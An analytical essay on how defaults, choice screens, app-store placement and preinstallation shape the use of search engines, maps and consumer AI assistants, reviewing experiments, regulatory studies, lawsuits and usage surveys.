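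A delayed choice screen, which would have people try Bing before choosing a search engine, would cut Google's share by less, about 15 points, but would leave consumers about as well off as they are now. The Switch Bonus group went through roughly the same process. Allcott and colleagues concede that such a screen would be hard to implement. It would also inconvenience everyone for the sake of the minority who change their minds. It is more useful as a demonstration that trying an alternative changes what people use more than being offered a choice does.

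Data sharing has almost no effect in the simulation because it would barely improve Bing's results, and users don't respond much to better results. Using Bing's own logs, the researchers estimate that access to Google's data would raise the click rate on Bing's top result only from 23.5% to 24.8%. To some people in the Switch Bonus group, the extension secretly showed each page of Bing results in reverse order. These users noticed the worse results and rated Bing lower, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be chance, although the true effect could also be as large as 9 points. Mehta's opinion describes internal Google experiments in which much worse results similarly cost the company little revenue.

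These estimates suggest that the benefits of scale are modest, at least those that come from data on searches and clicks. The researchers call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, since it extrapolates from new search terms to all searches. The estimates still count against the argument that weaker search engines need more users in order to improve, and so against Chen and Schwartz's worry that choice screens help consumers now but deprive the weaker firm of the scale it needs to compete later.

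### How far the experiment can be trusted

The experiment covered only desktop computers and excluded those managed by employers, so the tiny switching cost may not apply everywhere. The researchers could not carry out parts of the experiment on phones, where changing a default may be harder because people can search from several places outside the browser. On computers managed by employers, users may be unable to change the default at all.

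The participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall and were used to doing small tasks for money, so they may have been unusually willing to switch search engines for $1. This casts some doubt on the estimates of how strongly people prefer Google, but it's harder to see why it would produce a large gap between the Active Choice and Switch Bonus groups. Reweighting the sample by age, income and education led to similar conclusions.

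The study also considered only two search engines. A user choosing between Google and Bing faces a simpler decision than one looking at a list of twelve names, most of them unfamiliar. Three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, another has consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data.

### Europe, Russia and Turkey

Real policies provide a check on the desktop experiment. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2023) compared three that tried to loosen Google's hold on Android phones.

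In Russia, Android users saw a choice screen offering Google, Mail.ru and Yandex, a Russian search engine that was already popular there. In the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), people saw a choice screen only when they set up a new phone, and the engines listed changed regularly. Turkey's competition authority made Google change its contracts so that phone makers could negotiate with other companies over the default, but it did not require a choice screen.

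The economists used difference-in-differences. They measured how much Google's share of mobile searches changed in each place after the policy began, then subtracted the change over the same period in countries without such a policy. If Google's share fell by 5 points in one country and by 1 point in the comparison countries, the estimated effect would be 4 points. The method works only if Google's share would have changed similarly in all these countries without the policy, which is a strong assumption, especially for Russia.

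Their 2023 working paper estimated that Google's share fell by less than 2 percentage points in the European Economic Area, about 7 in Russia and about 12 in Turkey. The published version estimates falls of under 1 point in Europe and over 10 in both Russia and Turkey. These revisions show that the exact figures are uncertain, but the fall was much smaller in Europe in both versions.

One reason is that the European screen reached few people. Most people already had a phone and would not see the screen until they bought another. The working paper estimates that showing it on every Android phone would have reduced Google's share by about 3 percentage points. That is much less than the drop in Russia, where the screen went to all Android users, so reach can explain only part of the gap.

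Yandex probably explains much of the rest, because it was a strong competitor that Russians knew well, and most European countries had nothing comparable. Within Europe, too, better-known engines gained more when they were on the screen. Google also allocated places on the European screen by auction, so the most popular local rival did not always appear. Decarolis and his coauthors estimate that guaranteeing that rival a place would have taken about 3 points from Google.

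This fits the American experiment. A choice screen helps people who already want a search engine other than the default, and Russia had many more of them than Germany or France. It does little for an engine that people have never used and assume is worse.

The Turkish case is closer to the simulation in which Bing becomes the default. Phone makers could now sell phones with another search engine as the default, and Yandex had the money and the motive to pay them to do so. Buyers who didn't care or didn't notice would then use Yandex without choosing it. It makes sense that more people switched this way than through the European choice screen, although the three places differ in too many ways to say how much each difference mattered.

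### Newer choice screens

Later evidence comes from Europe, where the Digital Markets Act requires browser choice screens. Nordqvist (2026), in *Browser choice screens lifted Firefox usage in Europe, researchers find*, reports that a working paper revised in November 2026 estimates that the screens raised the use of Firefox by 91% on iPhones and 13% on Android. These are relative increases, so a browser with 1% of users that grew by 91% would have 1.9%. The effect can therefore be very important to Firefox but barely noticeable to Apple or Google.

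The difference between iPhones and Android phones may again be partly due to how many users saw the screen. Apple showed its screen to existing iPhone owners when they next opened Safari, while on Android the screen appeared mainly on new devices.

Britain is now debating the same design questions. The Competition and Markets Authority wants to give people more choice of search engine on Android and in Chrome (Dent, 2026, *UK competition watchdog wants to give Android and Chrome users more search*). DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promotes itself on privacy, says the plan would leave out 30 million Android phones. It also objects to the layout, which reserves five places for the leading engines and leaves seven for everyone else. If 25 engines qualified, 20 would compete for those seven places, and each of those 20 would appear on 35% of screens (Rijo, 2026, *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen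 plan leaves 30 million Android phones out*). DuckDuckGo has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the European results suggest that both points matter. The regulator expects to decide by the end of 2026.

In July 2026, Switzerland's competition authority said that Google had recently removed the search choice screen from Android phones there, according to Digital Journal's *Swiss probe Google dropping search choice on Android phones* (2026). The removal may show whether the screen affected which search engines people used. If it did, Google's rivals should now lose market share among Swiss people with new phones, compared with people in neighboring countries.

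### The missing experiment on phones

None of these studies randomly changes the default on people's phones. *Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer of Princeton and the University of Melbourne, describes an experiment designed to do this. It has fifteen conditions, nine of them on iPhones. The researchers use Apple's Shortcuts feature, which can automate changes to a phone's settings, and collect browsing history from Safari.

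In one condition, a shortcut makes DuckDuckGo the default. In another, the shortcut shows people a list of five engines, and some versions of the list put Google last or leave it out. Other participants have to change their default and keep the new one for at least seven days, or read about DuckDuckGo first. Participants also rate search engines before and after, so the researchers can check whether opinions improve with use on phones as they did on desktops.

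The most useful comparison may be between people who read about DuckDuckGo and people who have to use it. If reading works about as well, regulators could correct mistaken beliefs cheaply. The desktop experiment suggests that experience matters, but it did not test whether information could replace it. Kandula and his coauthors had begun collecting data by September 2025 but do not appear to have published results.

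### From switching search engines to trying something new

All of this evidence is about brand share among people who already search. The desktop experiment was open only to people who had made at least ten searches in the previous twenty days, and they averaged about eleven searches a day both before and during it. Changing the default affected which engine they used but had no detectable effect on how much they searched. Decarolis and his coauthors likewise measured how searches were divided between engines.

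Search defaults depend on people's existing habit of searching. When someone's browser switches to Bing, she uses Bing the next time she searches, whether or not she meant to, and if she isn't paying attention, she keeps using it. Someone who has never used an AI assistant has no such habit, so if she ignores the one that appears on her phone, she remains a non-user. The 34% in the search experiment would therefore be a badly misleading estimate of how many people will use whatever assistant their phone comes with.

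The closest parallel to a default search engine is a default AI assistant that takes over something people already do. Android owners who already said "Hey Google" tried Gemini without deciding to, much as the woman with the bus timetable tried Bing. An assistant that people have to open from a new icon lacks this advantage, even if it comes installed on every phone.

The finding about experience is more likely to carry over to AI assistants. People misjudged Bing before they had used it, and two weeks of using it changed far more choices than an invitation to switch did. Many people who have never tried an AI assistant may be making a similar mistake. If so, using one for a while could win over some who would say no if asked. But participants in the experiment used Bing for those two weeks because they were paid to, under a rule that 90% of their searches had to go there. Few people will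 use a new assistant that much just because it is available.

Experience also doesn't always improve people's opinions. Bing users who spent two weeks with Google were no more likely to choose it afterwards than those who had only been given a choice, presumably because they already knew what Google was like. The model assumes that people never overrate an engine they have not tried. That is reasonable for Bing, but AI assistants have been widely publicized, and some people will expect more than they get. Newcomers to AI assistants also have to learn what to ask for and when to believe the answer, whereas someone who can use Google can use Bing at once.

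To measure how a default affects adoption, researchers would have to start with people who do not use AI assistants. They could choose half of these people at random, put an assistant behind a button that those people already press every day, and count how many people in each half were using any assistant two months later.

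## How much do app-store placement and preinstallation matter?

People usually have to discover an app, install it and remember to open it, unlike a default search engine. App stores are therefore a closer parallel than search defaults to the way many people first encounter an AI assistant. However, outside researchers can rarely see what people do with an app after they download it.

### How people find apps

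Apple says most App Store downloads follow a search in the store, though it has a reason to emphasize this because it sells ads in the results. The order of the results makes little difference to someone who searches for "ChatGPT" and so has already heard of it, unless an ad for a rival comes first. It has much more influence on someone who searches for "AI chatbot", since most people look at only the first few results.

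People also find apps through popularity charts and lists chosen by the store's editors. Developers can buy ads, and some have tried to climb the charts by paying people to download their apps. The developer of a preinstalled app doesn't need any of this to get the app onto people's phones. The store's owner can also remove apps, as Apple and Google do with some harmful ones.

Apple does not publish the formula behind its App Store charts, but they mainly reflect recent downloads rather than use. An app that nearly everyone has already installed can fall in the charts even as its use grows, and a new app with far fewer users can pass it.

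### Does a high rank cause downloads?

Apps rank highly partly because they are good, so the strong sales of top-ranked apps don't show that rank itself increases demand. *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand* (Carare, 2012) addressed this problem by using daily data on the 100 best-selling apps in Apple's store to estimate how an app's rank on one day affected demand for it on the next. Buyers were willing to pay about $4.50 more for a top-ranked app than for the same app unranked, a large premium when many apps cost a dollar or two. The effect fell steeply over the first few places but was still large enough to matter for apps in the top 50.

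We can't convert $4.50 into a number of downloads for AI apps, because most of them are free to install. The estimate also covers only demand one day later. A high rank brings in buyers, who help keep the rank high. The effect of a brief push might therefore last for weeks, or it might fade as soon as people find out what the app is like.

In an experiment published in 2008, Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested how long a false ranking can last, using songs instead of apps. About 12,000 people listened to songs by unknown bands on a website and could download the ones they liked. Some of them saw a popularity chart that showed the least popular songs as the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs in total when the chart was wrong, which is one of the few hints that placement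 can affect how much people use a whole category, and not just which product they pick. Judging an AI assistant probably takes longer than judging a song, so a mediocre assistant might keep an undeserved lead for longer.

Raluca Ursu's 2018 study used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some visitors hotels in random order, so a hotel's position had nothing to do with its quality. Visitors were more likely to click on hotels near the top, but once they had clicked on one, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. If apps work the same way, a good position gets more people to look at an app but doesn't affect whether they install it after looking.

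### Removing a link to Google Maps

Until January 2024, people in the EU who searched Google for a restaurant on a computer often saw a map they could click to open Google Maps. Google then made the map unclickable and removed the link to Google Maps from the results page. In *An update on our compliance with the DMA*, Google lists this among more than 20 changes it made to its search engine to comply with the Digital Markets Act, and complains that such changes have made things worse for European users.

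*Is Competition Only One Click Away?* (Pape and Rossi, 2026) measured the effect by comparing 25 EU countries with 27 countries elsewhere, from a year before the change to a year after it. The study used the same difference-in-differences method that economists had applied to search choice screens. France's national research agency funded the work.

Searches for "Google Maps" rose by more than 21% in the EU relative to the other countries, and so did searches for "maps", as many people who could no longer click on the map typed in what they wanted instead. Total desktop visits to Google Maps did not change significantly, and Pape and Rossi estimate only about a 4% probability that visits fell by more than 5%. They detected no gain for Bing Maps. Searches for Apple Maps may have risen by about 28%, but that result depends on how the researchers treat weeks with too few searches to measure,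 and the increase was tiny compared with the number of searches for Google Maps.

France is the most interesting case because it had a popular local alternative, the mapping service Mappy, which French people searched for more often than Google Maps before the change. Afterward, searches for Mappy fell slightly and Google Maps overtook it. If people had been using Google Maps mainly because it was one click away, searches for Mappy should have risen.

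This is weak evidence that placement doesn't matter for maps. Before Google removed its link, only about a fifth of desktop visits to Google Maps in the EU came from search engines, while 70% came from people who typed the address or used a bookmark. Google also didn't replace the link with a competitor's, and people who searched for "maps" still found Google Maps among the top two results. On phones, the map stayed clickable throughout 2024.

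The traffic figures are noisy estimates from Semrush, a marketing company. In these estimates, visits to Google Maps grew by 52% in the EU and 54% in the comparison countries within a single year, which seems too fast for a mature product. A change in how Semrush estimates traffic might explain this growth. Such a change would not bias the comparison if it affected both groups equally, but it would make the exact numbers less reliable.

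Some evidence supports Google's complaint that service got worse. The average visit to Google Maps became about 5% shorter, and the share of visits that ended within ten seconds rose by 16%. One possible reason is that the results page kept a "directions" button, which took people to a route they may not have wanted. Pape and Rossi suggest that a choice screen for maps might have done more for competition. Based on the record of choice screens for search, it would probably have helped only services people already knew and liked.

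### Replacing Google Maps on the iPhone

Apple made a much bigger change in September 2012, when its iOS 6 update removed Google's maps and installed Apple's own maps app. Google had supplied the maps on every iPhone since the first. The new app was bad enough that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, apologized and suggested alternatives while Apple improved it. Google released its own maps app for the iPhone that December, and millions of people downloaded it within days.

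A year after Apple Maps replaced Google Maps as the iPhone's preinstalled map app, the measurement firm comScore estimated that several times as many American iPhone owners were using Apple Maps as Google Maps. So Apple kept most of these users with a product that had started out clearly worse, even though Google Maps was better known, free and easy to download.

Preinstallation was not the only reason people used Apple Maps. For about three months there was no Google Maps app to install, which gave people time to get used to Apple's. Apple Maps also improved. It was the default too, so when someone tapped an address in an email, the iPhone opened Apple Maps even if Google Maps was installed. Some of the people comScore counted may have preferred Google Maps and used Apple Maps only when the phone opened it.

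Still, most people went along when Apple put a different product behind an icon and a tap they already used, whereas people in Europe found another way to Google's maps after Google removed a shortcut to them. Many people in the Bing experiment also went along with a substitute. Apple's removal of the old maps may also explain why it did better with a poor product than Microsoft did with its early browsers, since Netscape's users still had Navigator when Explorer arrived.

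Nearly all of these people already used digital maps, so both cases concern brand share, not category adoption.

### xAI's lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI

The dispute over app-store placement extended to AI apps in August 2025, when Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and his social network, X, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. xAI makes Grok, a rival to ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Apple and OpenAI over alleged anticompetitive practices* (2025) reports that the companies first alleged that Apple had manipulated the App Store to give OpenAI an unfair advantage. Musk had also objected that Apple's editors never included Grok in their "Must Have" list, where ChatGPT often appeared, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI mocks Musk's math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (2025).

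The other main complaint was about a deal, announced in June 2024, to build ChatGPT into Apple's operating systems, including the iPhone's, so that Siri could pass questions to it. xAI called the deal exclusive and said it gave Apple a reason to keep Grok out of sight in the store. It also said the deal supplied OpenAI with billions of prompts that competitors could not use to train their own models. Google's search data would apparently do little for Bing, but prompts may help a chatbot more than clicks help a search engine.

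Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. In a motion quoted in MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025), it wrote that its agreement with OpenAI was "expressly not exclusive" and that everyone knew it planned to work with other chatbots. Reuters' *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk's suit over competition claims* (2025) reports that Apple also denied that the deal harmed competition. 9to5Mac quotes Apple as saying that it aims to offer "safe discovery for users" on the App Store and works with many developers to make their apps more visible.

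The two sides partly meant different things by exclusivity. A contract can leave Apple free to add other chatbots even if, in practice, ChatGPT is the only one Siri offers. The code in iOS 27 that would add Claude to Siri fits Apple's account of its plans, but it appeared more than two years after the OpenAI deal.

In November 2025 Judge Mark Pittman let the case go ahead, adding that this was not a judgment on the merits (CTV News, *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*). On September 14, 2026, X and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called, asked the court to drop their claims against Apple, without giving a reason (Reuters, *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026). The case against OpenAI continues, but the court has refused to let OpenAI see the confidential settlement with Apple, on the grounds that it isn't relevant to the remaining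 claims (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

No court has therefore decided whether Apple favored ChatGPT in its store. Apple's records of downloads and ranks would be the best evidence. Without them, researchers could make a rough check by comparing the two apps' ranks in Apple's store with their ranks in Google's, which Apple doesn't control. If Apple began to favor ChatGPT because of the deal, ChatGPT should have gained on its rivals in Apple's store after June 2024 but not in Google's. Even then, the gain could have come from publicity around the deal, which may have led more iPhone owners to download ChatGPT.

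### DeepSeek at the top of the chart

The free chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, passed ChatGPT on the American App Store chart in January 2025, although the company had no deal with Apple and the app was not preinstalled on phones. Later that year, before suing, Musk said that Apple made it impossible for any of OpenAI's competitors to reach the top of the chart. SiliconANGLE notes that users of his social network replied that DeepSeek had briefly done so.

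This refutes the word "impossible", but it does not show that Apple treated everyone equally, because a popular enough app can top a chart that is biased against it. Grok was also in a different position from DeepSeek, which had just released a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a much lower cost and received news coverage around the world that same week. Few apps get that kind of publicity, and the rest have more need of a place on an editor's list.

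ChatGPT did not need Apple's help to become popular either. It was already the best-known chatbot when Apple announced the integration, more than a year after ChatGPT's iPhone app came out in May 2023. The deal may have helped it stay ahead.

DeepSeek's time at the top of the app-store chart shows that a great many people downloaded the app within a few days. Because the chart is based on recent downloads, the ranking is no evidence that they kept using it.

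### Trials or lasting use?

Charts and editors' lists probably do much more to get people to try an app than to keep them using it. Carare's result is about app purchases, and the Expedia study suggests that position loses its influence once people have taken a closer look. The users gained through placement are also likely to be less keen than those who went looking for the app.

Suppose 100,000 people search for an assistant by name and install it, and 30,000 of them still use it three months later. The app store's editors then feature it on a list, and another 100,000 people who were only browsing install it. Of these, 10,000 still use it after three months. The list has doubled installations but raised lasting use by only a third. If some of those 10,000 gave up another assistant, the total number of people using AI assistants has grown by less than 10,000.

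Apple Maps is the main exception, seemingly because its placement affected people repeatedly. An app-store chart affects someone once, when they choose what to install. The iPhone opened Apple Maps every time someone tapped an address, so people kept using it long after they first tried it.

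## Have AI assistants spread faster where platforms put them in front of people?

ChatGPT became the most popular AI assistant without a phone operating system, browser or search engine of its own to promote it, so an assistant can spread very fast without an incumbent platform. Google and Meta have each announced a billion users for assistants that come with products people already had, but in the US far fewer people choose either as their main assistant. The platforms' contribution is harder to measure because the assistants launched at different times and differ in quality, and their makers count users differently.

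### The race to a billion users

The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* measures how long each assistant took to reach a billion users after launch, using the companies' own totals. Meta AI, which Meta put inside WhatsApp and Instagram, reached a billion monthly users in 20 months. Gemini took about 41 months from the March 2023 launch of its predecessor, Bard. ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users.

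Weekly counts leave out people who use ChatGPT less often, so it must have reached a billion monthly users sooner. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) dates that to May 2026 for the mobile app, 41 or 42 months after ChatGPT's launch, which is about as long as Gemini took.

Last summer's announcements made the difference less clear. At the end of July, OpenAI said it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), but OpenAI did not say whether the count was weekly or monthly. On August 11, Google announced that Gemini had passed a billion monthly users, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*. By late September, OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users.

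The tie between ChatGPT and Gemini also depends on Google's count. In May, when Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini, Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. The figures could both be right, because Google counts people who use Gemini anywhere in its ecosystem, and an outside firm may miss some of them, such as people who only talk to Gemini by holding down the power button.

In Sensor Tower's data, ChatGPT had more monthly users than Gemini did at about the same age. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues used the firm's mobile data in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* to estimate that about 392 million people opened ChatGPT's app on a typical day in December 2025, or 43.5% of its monthly users. That implies about 900 million monthly users three years after launch, not counting people who used only the website. Gemini had 662 million when it was slightly older. ChatGPT benefited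 from having almost no competition at first, but Gemini launched when people already knew what a chatbot was.

Meta AI's total of a billion users is the hardest to interpret. Meta has not updated it since May 2025, and some of those people may have used Meta AI while looking for an old message, since it can be reached from WhatsApp's search bar.

### Why ChatGPT's share fell while its audience grew

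Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT had 46.4% of the world's AI assistant users in May 2026, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*. Digital Applied (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share was 65.3% in December 2024 and 52.8% a year later.

These are shares of unique users across each assistant's app and website. ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion users in May, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Dividing each number by the matching share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, so the total seems to be the sum of all the assistants' audiences, with anyone who uses two assistants counted twice. If a ChatGPT user also opens Gemini once in a month, ChatGPT's share falls even if she uses ChatGPT as much as before.

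Cohen and his coauthors get a very different result from the same firm's data. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 52.8% of users by the app-and-web measure, but 78.5% of the people who used an assistant's mobile app on a typical day. Gemini had about 12.5% of those daily app users and Claude about 0.5%. The two measures cover different devices, but much of the gap comes from people opening ChatGPT more often. On a typical day, only 17% of Gemini's monthly app users opened it.

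The study concludes that Google's distribution gets people to install Gemini but hasn't yet persuaded them to use it regularly. That may be right, but the figure for Claude was only 19.5%, and Claude had no consumer platform. Infrequent use is therefore not a reliable sign that a platform supplied the users. (Many people use Claude for work on a computer, which these data leave out.)

Gemini's users have since become more active. Google said in July 2026 that the number of people using Gemini daily had tripled in a year, according to Prokerala's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026). Monthly users grew more slowly, so a larger share of them must now use it on any given day. Huang's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts average use at about 215 minutes a month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini.

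The measurement firm Comscore estimated that Gemini's share of US prompts across seven assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50% (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Comscore did not disclose how many people it tracked. But prompt share is better evidence of real use than a count of monthly users, because people who open an assistant by accident send few prompts.

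### Trying an assistant and relying on one

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American AI users in June 2026 which assistants they had used in the past month and which they used for each of six kinds of task. A person's main assistant was the one they used for most of those tasks. The last column below divides the main-assistant figure by the past-month figure.

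| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Users who make it their main assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |

Gemini reaches nearly as many of these people as ChatGPT does, but Gemini users are half as likely to make it their main assistant. Copilot and Claude have about the same number of users, but Claude users are nearly twice as likely to make it their main assistant. Hardly anyone relies mainly on Meta AI. We would expect roughly this pattern if platforms are good at getting people to try an assistant but much less good at getting them to keep using it, though ChatGPT's early start could also explain its lead.

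About four in five people had tried a second assistant, but only 43% used different assistants for different tasks. People whose main assistant was Gemini were the least likely to do so, at 38%, and Zou describes Gemini as a "settled default" for them. They also reported the lowest switching costs, so if inertia keeps them on Gemini, it is probably not because leaving seems hard.

Zou works at Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, and recruited participants through Prolific, the paid-survey site also used for the Bing experiment. The survey weights people by age and education to resemble American AI users, but this can't correct for any unusual eagerness to try new software. In a national survey from February, about half of chatbot users had used Gemini and about an eighth had used Claude. Zou's figures are 77% and 34%. Growth between February and June explains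 some of the difference, but probably not all of it, so the survey is more reliable for comparing assistants than for estimating what share of people have used each one.

The survey also provides some evidence that assistants are experience goods. Among people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. That gap is 35 points, while ChatGPT's was 24. But because the survey was taken at a single time, it doesn't show whether using Claude made people trust it or whether people who already trusted it were more likely to sign up.

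### Did platforms bring in people who would not have used AI?

The February survey is the best available evidence on category adoption in the US. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report published in June, surveyed 5,119 adults. About 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. (Pew changed the wording of the question in between, so the increase is approximate.)

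Some 44% of adults said they used ChatGPT, which leaves only about 5% who used other chatbots but not ChatGPT. That group includes everyone who adopted Gemini, Copilot or Meta AI through a platform and never used ChatGPT. Platforms may have had a larger effect than this suggests, since some people could have started with the assistant on their phone and moved to ChatGPT later. But ChatGPT reached about nine in ten American chatbot users, even though most people have to seek it out.

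The picture is a little different for older people. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* gives these figures:

| Assistant | Adults aged 18 to 29 | Adults aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 61% | 19% |
| Gemini | 30% | 11% |
| Copilot | 17% | 10% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 10% |
| Claude | 10% | 1% |

Younger people are three times as likely as older people to use ChatGPT and ten times as likely to use Claude, but only slightly more likely to use Meta AI. Many older people already use WhatsApp, Facebook or Windows, so they come across Meta AI and Copilot without looking for them. Roughly a quarter of people over 65 use a chatbot and 19% use ChatGPT, so perhaps one in four older chatbot users does not use ChatGPT, compared with one in ten chatbot users overall. These percentages are small and rounded, so this is weak evidence, but it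 is the best in these surveys that platforms reach people who would not have looked for AI.

Six in ten of the remaining non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason they don't use chatbots, while less than a third said the same of not knowing how. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year. About nine in ten adults have heard of chatbots, so lack of awareness isn't a common obstacle, as it was for new browser versions in the 1990s. An icon on the home screen won't do much for people who know about chatbots and aren't interested, though some might change their minds after using one for a while, as some Google users did with Bing.

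New models may have drawn more people to AI assistants than platforms did. Cohen and his coauthors compared the number of people using any of the assistants in the 30 days before and after each of fifteen major releases by six AI companies. The total rose every time, by 13.7% on average. For example, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, ChatGPT's audience grew too.

The study calls this a correlation and does not claim that the releases caused the growth. The market roughly tripled over the period, so most 30-day windows would have shown growth even without a release. In early 2025 ChatGPT's app was gaining an average of 1.2 million daily users every day, so any rival that launched a model then would have appeared to enlarge the market. A fairer test would compare these windows with similar ones without a major model release.

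None of the fifteen events in the study was a change in distribution, so it can't be used to measure how much platforms helped. Its data is evidence against the idea that Gemini grew by draining users from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share of daily app users fell from 89% to 79% during the study, but the number of daily app users rose from 122 million to 392 million, so ChatGPT still gained users.

### AI answers in Google Search

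Platforms have reached the most people with AI that users did not ask for. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Google introduced them widely in May 2024, so they reached more people in about two years than ChatGPT has in four. AI Mode, a more chatbot-like version of search that people have to open, has more than a billion.

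Someone can count as a "user" of AI Overviews just by searching. Pew's survey is more useful because Pew asked American adults whether they read AI summaries. 60% said they did, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure. Since 49% use chatbots, these answers imply that at least 11% of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot, and more do if some chatbot users skip the summaries.

These people, at least, read AI-written answers only because a platform put the answers in front of them. It is less clear whether they have adopted a new category of product. They kept searching as before while Google changed what search produced, and reading a summary about opening hours did not teach them to draft a letter with AI. AI Overviews are therefore more like version diffusion in search than the adoption of an assistant.

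AI Mode is closer to an assistant. 9to5Google (2025) reported that it had an audience of 100 million in July 2025, so it grew about tenfold in a year. But Google also extended it to many more countries during that year, and without country-level figures we can't tell how much of the growth came from wider availability and how much from growing interest.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says that people who use the AI features search more. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports him saying that AI investments were driving query growth, which had reached its highest rate in five years. People may search more because they find the features useful, but those who already search a lot are also likely to be the first to try new search features. It is also unclear whether AI summaries lead people to chatbots or make chatbots less necessary. Google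 could find out by hiding the summaries from a random group of searchers and counting how many of them used any assistant over the following months.

### Why did Gemini grow?

Gemini had 90 million monthly users in October 2024, 350 million in March 2025 and 650 million in October 2025, according to figures that 9to5Google collected from Google and court documents. It passed 750 million by the end of 2025 and a billion in August 2026.

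Many analysts credit Google's platforms for Gemini's growth. Huang of Sensor Tower attributes much of it to Gemini's place in Android and Google's other services. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* argues that rivals with their own ecosystems can put AI in front of people in ways that ChatGPT can't match at scale.

But Google already owned Android, Chrome and Search in October 2024, when Gemini had less than a tenth of its current audience, so something else must have changed. Google may have begun to use its platforms more aggressively. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, released in early 2025, opened Gemini when people held down the side button, and Google moved many other Android owners from Google Assistant to Gemini.

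Gemini also got better. In August 2025 Google released an image editor nicknamed Nano Banana, and Cohen and his coauthors found that downloads of Gemini rose by 373%. Google credited the editor with 23 million new users by September, less than a tenth of the 300 million that Gemini gained between March and October. Use per person rose as well. Google said that queries tripled from one quarter to the next, and in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* the company reported much higher engagement per user after it released Gemini 3. Putting an assistant on people's phones doesn't so easily explain why those who already had it started using it more.

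Better models explain Gemini's growth less well in the summer of 2026. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Google had promised its new flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June but had not released it when Gemini passed a billion users. By then, rivals had launched models widely considered more powerful. Yet Gemini had gained about 100 million users since May. The delay may not have mattered much to ordinary users, because most people don't pay for an assistant and the strongest models are often reserved for those who do.

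A recent change could help test how much model quality affects use. On October 9, according to Rijo, Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, the least capable model in the app, while paying users kept the better ones. Gemini's placement on phones did not change. If model quality drives use, free users should have used Gemini less after that date, relative to paying users. If they did not, habit and convenience probably matter more.

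Comparing iPhone and Android owners would test the platform explanation more directly. A better model should attract both groups in the same country alike, but a new default on Android should mainly affect Android owners. In December 2025, 87.4% of Gemini's mobile users were on Android, compared with 62.5% of Claude's. That fits the platform explanation, but Gemini is also popular in countries such as India, where most people have Android phones anyway. Researchers could use Sensor Tower's data to answer the question by comparing adoption on the two kinds of phone in each country, before and after each change to Android's defaults.

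### What Copilot and Claude add

Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot, comes with Windows and has its own key on many new keyboards, yet its website receives about 1% of visits to AI assistants' sites. That understates its use, since people can open Copilot from Windows or the Edge browser without visiting the site. In Pew's survey, 17% of American adults said they used it. Some of them probably meant Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version their employer provides. In Zou's survey, 72% of Copilot's paying users had a plan from work or school.

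Even on the generous figures, few people rely on Copilot, so supplying an assistant with nearly every new PC is not enough to make it popular. It is hard to blame a weak model, because for most of Copilot's history Microsoft built it on models from OpenAI, whose own assistant was more popular.

We can't conclude from this comparison that Windows did nothing for Copilot, since perhaps almost nobody would use Copilot without it. We also can't tell why Gemini did better, because we are comparing only two companies and they differ in many ways. People carry phones everywhere, and Gemini took over a button and a spoken phrase that many of them already used, whereas Copilot usually appeared as one more icon on a computer. Google also had its own models, a popular image editor and a search engine where it could advertise.

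It would be more informative to compare Copilot use on the same laptop model with and without a Copilot key, since some models gained the key partway through production. If buyers of the later machines use Copilot much more than buyers of the earlier ones, and also use AI more in total, then the key increases use beyond what Microsoft's other promotion achieved.

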